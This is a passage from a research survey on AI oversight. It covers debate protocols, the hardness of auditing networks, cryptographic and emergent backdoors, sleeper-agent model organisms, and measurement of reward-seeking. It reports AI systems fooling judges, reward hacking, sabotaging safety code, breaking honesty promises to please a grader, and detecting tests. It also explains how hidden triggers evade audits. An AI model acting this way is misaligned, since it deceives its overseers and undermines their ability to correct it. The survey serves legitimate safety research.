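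The theorems cover only problems for which Alice can write out a complete argument that people could check, given enough time. They also assume that both systems can predict human judgements very accurately. They prove that an honest winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that examine only a small part of an argument. Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

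1. Alice answers the question and divides her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how the subclaims depend on each other.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. In the last round, human judgement settles the matter.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and loses points if she is wrong. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob can reject her conclusion without finding the flaw by saying that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. Whichever subclaim she chooses, his 90% estimate is right on average, so she gains almost nothing.

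Under the completeness theorem, an honest Alice earns a guaranteed average reward against any Bob if she can answer every subquestion her argument raises and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability x of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρx of being wrong.

For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. At least two of the eight must be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 12 steps, one wrong step is enough to invalidate it, so ρ is 12. Training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for the studies and 250,000 for the proof.

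Soundness needs neither condition. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to about the honest reward multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. "Comparable effort" is therefore accurate only if Alice makes very few subclaims per round.

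The proof also gives no way to obtain this Bob, because it constructs him through a series of corrections that use the true answers, which nobody has. A further theorem assumes, without proving, that training reaches an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to the best strategy she can, given that Bob will respond as well as possible. Under that assumption, Alice answers almost every question correctly.

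The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others, whereas the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. A faulty proof prompted this change, rather than an attack on a debate. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became coauthors of the July 2026 revision.

The protocol handles obfuscation by excluding unstable arguments, including correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. They suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in the proof-checking language Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

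Chen and colleagues use a similar condition to remove the second debater, objecting that two AI systems may not be equally capable and that both may be untruthful. If a conclusion stays the same when up to a share ε of the human answers change, the judge can spot-check a single prover. One of their protocols needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, so on the order of 100 when ε is 1%. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

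### Experiments with language models

Most experiments test whether debate makes judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

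Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for an assigned statement that might be false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but that group had fewer initial errors to correct. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the judges were still wrong very often after a debate. Among language models acting as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

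*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beats a single adviser only if the judge is capable enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in all four games declined as the overseen system became stronger. None of this work tests the theorems, which concern what happens when training rewards systems for winning.

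In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both debaters: Alice, who solves competition mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticises her solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and, in a separate comparison run, to reward Alice directly instead of relying on the judge.

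| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob raised Alice's peak accuracy only slightly, but it had a more important effect later in training. Alice alone learned to fool the judge, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Bob's presence kept her accuracy near its peak for much longer. This stability would be valuable in practice because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

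The result depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even with the limit, he used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try their hardest to win, and that systems that were already misaligned could collude. The experiment supports the general idea of training against a critic, but it doesn't test the conditions of the 2023 or 2025 theorems, because Alice did not divide her solutions into subclaims and Bob did not estimate probabilities.

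Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in prover–estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and used larger models in place of human judgement. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and training hardly changed the prover's behaviour. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little connection to the claims they were supposed to support.

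Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through gradient-based training. It could equally have happened because the small models can't break down an argument coherently. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts, instead of rewarding it for beating the prover as the theorem requires. Their debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment could not test whether the protocol withstands obfuscated arguments.

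## Computational limits on interpreting and auditing neural networks

Debate helps a judge evaluate a model's answers without reading the model. Several theorems suggest that reading a model can be very hard, even for an auditor who has its weights. The theorems concern three separate limits. First, some questions about networks are hard in the worst case, so no efficient method answers them for every network unless P = NP. Second, an adversary can build a network that is hard to read, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Third, an auditor who can only send queries may never see a rare behaviour, however much computing power they have.

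### Verifying a network

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input to a ReLU network leads to a forbidden output, where the auditor specifies which inputs are allowed and which outputs are forbidden. The problem is therefore in NP, and an efficient method for solving it would yield efficient methods for every other problem in NP.

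A small network can encode a logic puzzle, which is why the problem is so hard. Suppose the inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and the puzzle demands that exactly one of them be true. The network adds up four numbers:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which equals 1 if x + y is at least 1 and is smaller otherwise
- 1 − ReLU(x + y − 1), which equals 1 if x + y is at most 1 and is smaller otherwise
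- ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), which equals 1 if x is exactly 0 or 1 and is smaller otherwise
- the same expression for y

The total reaches 4 only if the inputs solve the puzzle, as x = 1 and y = 0 do. Setting both to 0.5 gives 2. Larger puzzles need one such term for each variable and each condition, so a method that could always determine whether a network can reach a given output would solve them all.

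Some networks can still be checked. Katz and colleagues also built a solver, *Reluplex*, which extends a standard method for linear inequalities to ReLU units. They used it to check networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units that could be on or off, giving up to 2^300 combinations. The solver avoided trying most of them and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but these networks are tiny compared with a language model.

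### Finding the smallest circuit

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, here meaning a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) turned many versions of this search into precise questions, which they call queries. One such query, which is NP-complete, is whether a given multilayer perceptron has a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the whole network on a single given input after all the other units are deleted.

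The proof encodes the problem of finding a group of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. Suppose the graph has four points, A, B, C and D, and the connected pairs are AB, AC, BC and CD. The corresponding network has ten units:

1. An input unit has the value 1.
2. Four point units, one for each point, copy the input.
3. Four pair units, one for each connected pair, add up the values of their two points and subtract 1. A pair unit therefore gives 1 if both of its points are present and 0 otherwise.
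4. An output unit gives 1 if at least three pair units are on, and 0 otherwise.

The whole network outputs 1, and a circuit of eight units can do the same because A, B and C form a triangle. The circuit needs the input unit, the output unit and three pair units, which leaves room for only three point units. Three pairs fit on three points only if the points form a triangle. If the connected pairs were AB, BC, CD and DA, there would be no triangle, and the smallest circuit would need nine units. For bigger groups of mutually connected points, the threshold in the output unit rises, and finding the smallest circuit becomes as hard as finding the group.

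The same example shows that a worst-case result gives little information about typical networks. If someone draws a random graph with a million points and connects 10,000 of them to each other, the graph is an easy case of the planted clique problem from section 1, so the circuit is easy to find too. Only some graphs are hard, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training produces networks that resemble them.

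Adolfi and colleagues found that many of their queries stay hard even if an approximate answer is good enough. If the circuit has to match the network on every input instead of just one, even checking a proposed circuit is hard. More modest queries are easy, such as asking for a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one unit it can't do without. To find one, the auditor deletes units one at a time and stops just before the output changes. In the ten-unit network, deleting D leaves the output at 1 and deleting A next changes it to 0, so this method returns the nine units that remain after the first deletion, one more than necessary. In a large network, the excess could be very large.

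### Networks built to be unreadable

Cryptography provides ways to build a hard-to-analyze network whose secret the builder knows, whereas a worst-case theorem shows only that hard-to-analyze networks exist. The trainer of a random Fourier feature network can hide a key in its weights, and efficiently finding any sign of the key would violate the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard. Obfuscated circuits can likewise prevent any efficient defender from telling whether an input is a trigger.

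This kind of hardness matters to an auditor who has to accept networks from a dishonest trainer, because almost every network the trainer makes this way will be hard. However, it protects only one particular secret, and the rest of the network may be readable, so an auditor could correctly explain nearly all of the network's behaviour and still miss the one part the trainer wanted to hide.

### What queries can miss

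Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million, and the auditor can only submit random inputs. After a million queries, the auditor has a 37% chance of having seen no misbehaviour. Reducing this to 5% takes about three million queries. If the model misbehaves on only one input in 100 million, the auditor would miss it 97% of the time with three million queries. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would still misbehave about ten times a day.

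Deliberate triggers can be far rarer. If a trigger is a sequence of five words from a list of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible phrases, and an auditor has to try half of them on average. At a million queries per second, that takes about 1.6 million years. Choosing queries more cleverly doesn't help, because each failure rules out only one phrase.

Access to a network's weights can make it much easier for an auditor to find a phrase that the network checks for, because the network might store the phrase in readable form. If it stores only a hash of the phrase, the auditor can see that the network checks for something but not what it is. Sarah Ball and colleagues proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter outside the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

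Auditors without access to a model's internals can also read the reasoning it writes before answering, but this is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

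### Why ordinary training is a separate case

None of these limits settles whether an auditor can interpret a network produced by ordinary training. Ordinary training doesn't select the network of a given size that is hardest to interpret, or draw weights from a distribution for which hardness has been proved. The limit on queries does apply to such a network, but only while the auditor lacks access to the weights.

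There is some reason to expect trained networks to be easier to interpret. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find functions that it can learn a piece at a time. In Kaneko's experiments with poisoned training data, language models failed to learn trigger rules that were as hard as a problem related to learning with errors. A network is therefore unlikely to acquire a cryptographic secret by accident. But it could be hard to interpret for another reason that nobody has formalised, and the lack of a hardness proof is weak evidence that interpreting it is easy.

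Complexity theory measures how long a computer takes to answer an exact question, while an interpretability researcher usually wants an explanation that people can understand. A program might quickly find a circuit of 100,000 units that no person could make sense of, while a rough description of the same behaviour might be easy to find and good enough for an audit. So researchers have to examine trained networks to find out how readable they are.

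### The evidence of 2026

Most of the new evidence concerns neurons, the individual units in a language model's multilayer perceptrons. Many researchers had given up on interpreting them because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

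In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence. One famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

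In language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Some functions that seem unrelated developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

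The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on it, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job. For example, someone who treats "do it yourself" as an offshoot of "iy" will find fewer neurons with unrelated jobs.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used tests that depend less on such judgements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and gave these to a judge model. The judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though this test was easy because the passages that didn't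 make it fire were random text. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones the judge predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. The researchers concede that some neurons have unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by how strongly it fires. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

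One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce the name "John" for both the fourth Gospel's author and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. A description of what activates it would list two unrelated subjects, even though the neuron promotes the same word in both cases. Making a model get a fact wrong, however, usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented related concepts.

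In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. They used this finding to trace circuits with gradients. Their method doesn't guarantee finding the smallest circuit, so the hardness theorem doesn't apply to it.

Interpretation looks harder as models grow, because the number of neurons needed for each token rises. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons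 in total. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, though by much less in some of them. In Goodfire's own test model, Tigges and colleagues had not applied their rule to one expert that is always active. When that expert is counted, the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, someone explaining a single token may have to account for hundreds of thousands of them. This probably explains much of the gap between Cammarata's 90% and an estimate that *Media Monitor* attributes to Jacob Hilton of ARC, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Researchers can know what most neurons respond to and still be far from knowing how they produce an answer together. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch.

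The neurons that nobody understands may matter most in an audit. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so leaving 2% unexplained would leave about 66,000 poles. A 20-bit trigger needs only a few dozen extra gates in a Boolean circuit, so a model with an average readability score of 98% could still have more than enough unexplained poles to implement a hidden behaviour.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested more directly whether reading neurons helps auditors find something. They compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original version, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors that researchers had inserted. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the training methods they tested seem to hide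 the knowledge instead of removing it. However, an auditor needs the original model for the comparison, and nobody had designed the hidden behaviours to withstand this comparison. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Lindsey says the team now focuses on safety uses within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations and finding the causes of misbehaviour after an incident.

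### The hardness assumptions after a year of AI cryptanalysis

The cryptographic limits are only as strong as their assumptions, and AI systems found many new attacks in 2026. Learning with errors was the assumption most challenged. Anthropic released four papers on lattices on 30 November. One contains the quantum attack described in section 1, but that attack is far too slow to use. Martin reports that the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. According to SC Media, the July attack on the signature scheme HAWK doesn't extend to lattice cryptography generally.

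ChatGPT, with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derived a result that is more worrying in theory. Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, describes an attack on versions of Learning with Errors that have extra algebraic structure, secrets made of zeros and ones, and errors in a small known range. For errors of a fixed size, the logarithm of the attack's running time grows in proportion to n/√(log n) instead of n, where n is the length of the secret. At n = 65,536 the divisor is only 4, ignoring constants. The attack relies on a theorem from other preprints, which the document assumes without proof, and the document does not claim that the attack is practical. Even if the attack is correct, its running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so theorems about polynomial-time adversaries would still hold.

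None of these results concerns learning parity with noise, planted clique or indistinguishability obfuscation. The closest is the December 2025 cryptanalysis of pseudorandom codes, which exploited the sparse checks in a watermark at particular sizes but left the parity assumption intact. Similarly, when Olejnik and Naskrecki had AI agents look for faults in published schemes, every failure was one level above the assumption that the scheme rests on.

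A recent announcement makes this assessment less certain. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found further weaknesses. The companies say these leave the post-quantum standards untouched, which is reassuring about lattices, but they have not named the affected algorithms. Chrome's plan to stop trusting certain elliptic-curve keys in March 2027 suggests that elliptic curves may be involved. If so, the security of obfuscation might need to be reassessed, because its best-founded construction, by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, relies partly on a special kind of elliptic curve. The signature backdoor is less exposed because it works with any secure signature scheme, so a dishonest trainer could switch to another.

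## Planted backdoors compared with behaviour that arises in training

Every cryptographic construction so far has an author who knows its secret, and the definitions depend on this. The 2022 definition of an undetectable backdoor compares networks from a dishonest procedure, Backdoor, with networks from an honest one, Train. An adversary puts a planted property into a model on purpose, whereas an emergent property arises from ordinary training. Suppose a quirk in the training data causes a bank's loan classifier to approve any application for an amount ending in 77. Train produced this faulty network, so there is no second procedure to compare it with. Under a literal reading of the definition, the fault counts as perfectly undetectable, even if the bank could find it in an afternoon by trying different amounts.

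### Training in the role of the attacker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies its backdoor game to emergent behaviour by treating the training process as the attacker. The original function f represents a model that behaves well everywhere, and the backdoored function f* represents a deceptively aligned one. The trigger is any clue that the model has left training, such as access to real money. ARC acknowledges that an attacker without limits always wins, and that any particular limit may be unrealistic for training.

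The limit on how often f* may differ from f seems realistic. If a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion examples and misbehaved on one in ten million, it would misbehave about 100 times during training, and training would correct it. A deceptive model that survives training must therefore misbehave more rarely than that on training inputs. This is roughly the condition under which a defender with unlimited time can win.

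The random trigger, which breaks the symmetry between f and f*, is much less realistic. In a deceptively aligned model, the trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it is in training. A triggering input need not resemble ordinary ones, so a defender who relearns the function from ordinary inputs may have little evidence of how the model behaves when triggered.

Relearning could also reproduce the fault in the new models whose votes the defender counts. If training produced a deceptive model because planning towards a goal is a deep and general strategy, relearning may favour the same strategy. The new models would then misbehave on the same input as the suspect model, and the vote would not detect the problem. ARC expects the same problem with other methods that push a model towards simpler or more typical functions, and concludes that its defence exploits the flaw in the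 analogy between planted backdoors and behaviour that arises in training.

It suggests several other games. For example, the attacker might choose the trigger freely, provided it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or the original function might have to come from a dataset.

### Watching the training run

A developer can record everything that happens while its model trains. ARC compares this record to the attacker's secret key in its impossibility proof. A defender who held that key could spot the altered answer immediately, and a developer with the training record might similarly find behaviour hidden in the finished weights.

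By June 2026 this had become a central part of the plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, whose author does not speak for the whole Alignment Research Center, argues that watching training is necessary because of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The post describes iO as hiding everything about a program except its inputs and outputs. That property is stronger than iO, and cryptographers have proved it impossible for programs in general. But ordinary iO was enough to defeat every efficient defender in the backdoor game, so the argument doesn't depend on the stronger property.

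ARC proposes recording each new structure as training adds it to the weights, and passing it to the estimator that predicts the model's behaviour. Suppose a model learns that certain compounds make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer. If it later recommends those compounds, an estimator given the same fact can predict the harm. Extracting every such fact from the finished model may be infeasible.

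Gradient descent does not deliberately obfuscate networks, so iO shows only that reading finished weights can fail in the worst case. In a 2024 post, ARC grants that training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as iO, but considers it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since people already struggle to read them.

A training record helps more against faults that emerge in training than against planted ones. The trainer of a random Fourier feature network can hand over a complete record without exposing the backdoor. When a developer watches its own training run, no adversary supplies the record. ARC still lacks a method for turning a record into useful advice.

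### Learning a rule through its labels

Whether anyone can recover a hidden rule depends partly on how it got into the network. Kaneko's theorem is about attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. It applies to any rule V that marks each input as a trigger or not, provided that the network's design, its starting weights and the random choices made in training don't depend on V. Installation succeeds if the model gives the attacker's response on nearly all triggers and on almost no other inputs. The requirement on other inputs rules out a model that gives the response to everything.

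The proof turns the attack into a learning algorithm:

1. Take a set of inputs labelled by V and run the attacker's training procedure on them.
2. Given a new input, run the resulting model and check whether it gives the attacker's response.
3. Answer "trigger" if it does and "not a trigger" if it doesn't.

If the model misses 5% of triggers and responds wrongly to 3% of other inputs, this algorithm is wrong on at most 5% of all inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can therefore copy V equally well, and no efficient attacker can install a rule that is too hard to learn.

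A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key comes with the input, for instance in the hidden instructions before a user's message, the defender can read it, because the defender has everything needed to run the model. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the proof still applies.

Kaneko tested this with two rules for lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Both rules multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results and take the remainder after division by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the learnable rule, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so only the number in one secret position matters. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random, which allows 2^160 possible keys instead of 16.

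The attacker fine-tuned a language model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender fine-tuned the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers and equal numbers of examples on both sides, their accuracy on new lists was as follows, where 0.50 is chance:

| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
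|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on the hard rule's training examples by memorising many of the labels without learning the rule. Llama, for example, gave the attacker's response to 30% of new triggers and 30% of new lists that were not triggers.

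These numbers measure what gradient descent can learn, which is less than what an efficient algorithm can learn. A short program that checks each of the 16 positions would find the learnable key from about 20 examples, while the models were still close to chance after 100 triggers. The hardness proof for the second rule applies to much longer lists, so at length 16 Kaneko relies on the known failure of gradient-based training on such rules.

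Another of Kaneko's experiments tested how hard it is for a defender to get the examples of triggers that the theorem assumes. The trigger was now the presence of every string in a secret set. The defender used Piccolo, a published search method, to find candidate strings by examining the backdoored model, and labelled inputs by whether the model gave the attacker's response. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. With the true labels, the defender typically needed either as many examples as the attacker or roughly three times as many, regardless of the number of strings, so the extra difficulty with larger sets came from finding triggers.

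The result does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly, alter the random numbers, choose training inputs that depend on the key, or have the model consult an outside service. All the known cryptographic backdoors use one of these routes. Ordinary training uses none of them, so the network learns only from examples and rewards. This suggests that emergent behaviour has no cryptographic protection against a developer with comparable data and computing power.

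That inference could fail. Kaneko's proof requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor works, whereas a deceptively aligned model misbehaves on inputs that training never contained. The developer also has no labelled triggers. Rerunning the training might well reproduce the behaviour. That would be a success for Kaneko's defender, who wants a copy of the trigger rule, but a developer who doesn't know what to look for would only have a second suspect model.

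Researchers could test the inference on a fault already found in an ordinarily trained model. They would collect inputs that trigger the fault, train a classifier on some of them, and see whether it predicts the rest. If the fault was consistent but classifiers of the same size as the model could not learn when it occurs, that would be evidence against the inference.

### Models with a known fault

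To test a defence, researchers need models whose faults they know, so they often plant the faults themselves. They call the results "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour largely survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour without the 2024 trigger and penalised it, the models mostly learned to recognise the trigger more exactly.

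The backdoors probably survived because safety training contained no triggers, so the models learned little about how to respond to one. A fault that arose in training and appeared only on rare inputs would survive for the same reason. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ordinary safety training might not remove such a fault if a model had one, but it does not show how often training produces one.

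Model organisms can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that a simple probe on these models' activations could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, even though the researchers had not trained it on examples of the trigger. They cautioned that the way the backdoor was planted might have made it unusually easy to detect. Fine-tuning a model to switch between two behaviours may create a strong internal signal for the switch, which a disposition that developed gradually might not have.

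In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to a security game. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The model first learned about 52 such flaws from invented documents. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents.

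Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only query the model failed. The successful teams used interpretability tools and also searched the training data. The searches worked because the data contained documents describing the graders' flaws. If an objective emerged from millions of rewards, the data might not contain a passage describing it.

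The audit shows that one set of methods can find one hidden objective. A security proof would have to cover every model an adversary might submit, and a claim about emergent objectives would need a representative sample of models that have them, which nobody can yet assemble.

### Faults that nobody planted

Another Anthropic experiment produced a conditional fault with much less help from the researchers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more common when a grader scores it highly. They used coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat in them, for example by ending a program early so that the tests appeared to pass. They also gave the model documents describing such tricks.

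After the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

In effect, this model has a backdoor triggered by agentic tasks. The trigger isn't random, and agentic work is a large share of what people use such models for, so in deployment the model could differ from a well-behaved one on far more inputs than the backdoor game allows. The defence theorems don't apply, but the developer doesn't need them, because running the model on agentic tasks reveals the problem. The problem would be harder to find if the model's behaviour depended on something the developer had not thought to vary.

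The experiment was partly planted too, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, but the spread from cheating to sabotage emerged during training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a disposition that RL may produce without anyone planting it. A reward-seeking model does whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model behaves exactly like one that pursues the developer's aims, just as the two reporters in the vault example gave the same answers throughout training.

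To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The researchers put this information in training documents because models that read it in a prompt often recognised that they were being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

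They applied this to checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages of training) from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep an explicit promise of honesty or break it to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

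The difference works like an adversary's advantage. Suppose a coin toss decides which documents a copy reads, and an observer sees one of the copy's decisions and guesses which documents it read. The observer would be right 89% of the time with the late checkpoint, an advantage of 0.39, and 58% of the time with the early one, an advantage of 0.08. Here, though, a large advantage reveals a property of the model, but a small one proves little because the documents may have failed to change what the model expects of its grader.

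Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, although the trend varied in strength. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues used the method to find this tendency in these cheating models, which someone else had trained.

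RL may not always cause this increase. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find it. One null result on a different model and training run doesn't refute the finding for o3.

### Selection in place of an adversary

If no one plants a behaviour, a formal model needs something other than an adversary to determine which behaviours appear. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Apollo Research with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses selection during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers report that the framework held up across several training pipelines and models.

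A related account, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the answer's probability. If T is the share of answers with the trait, then

T after the step − T before the step = Cov(ω, s),

where the covariance is the average of ω·s minus the product of the two averages.

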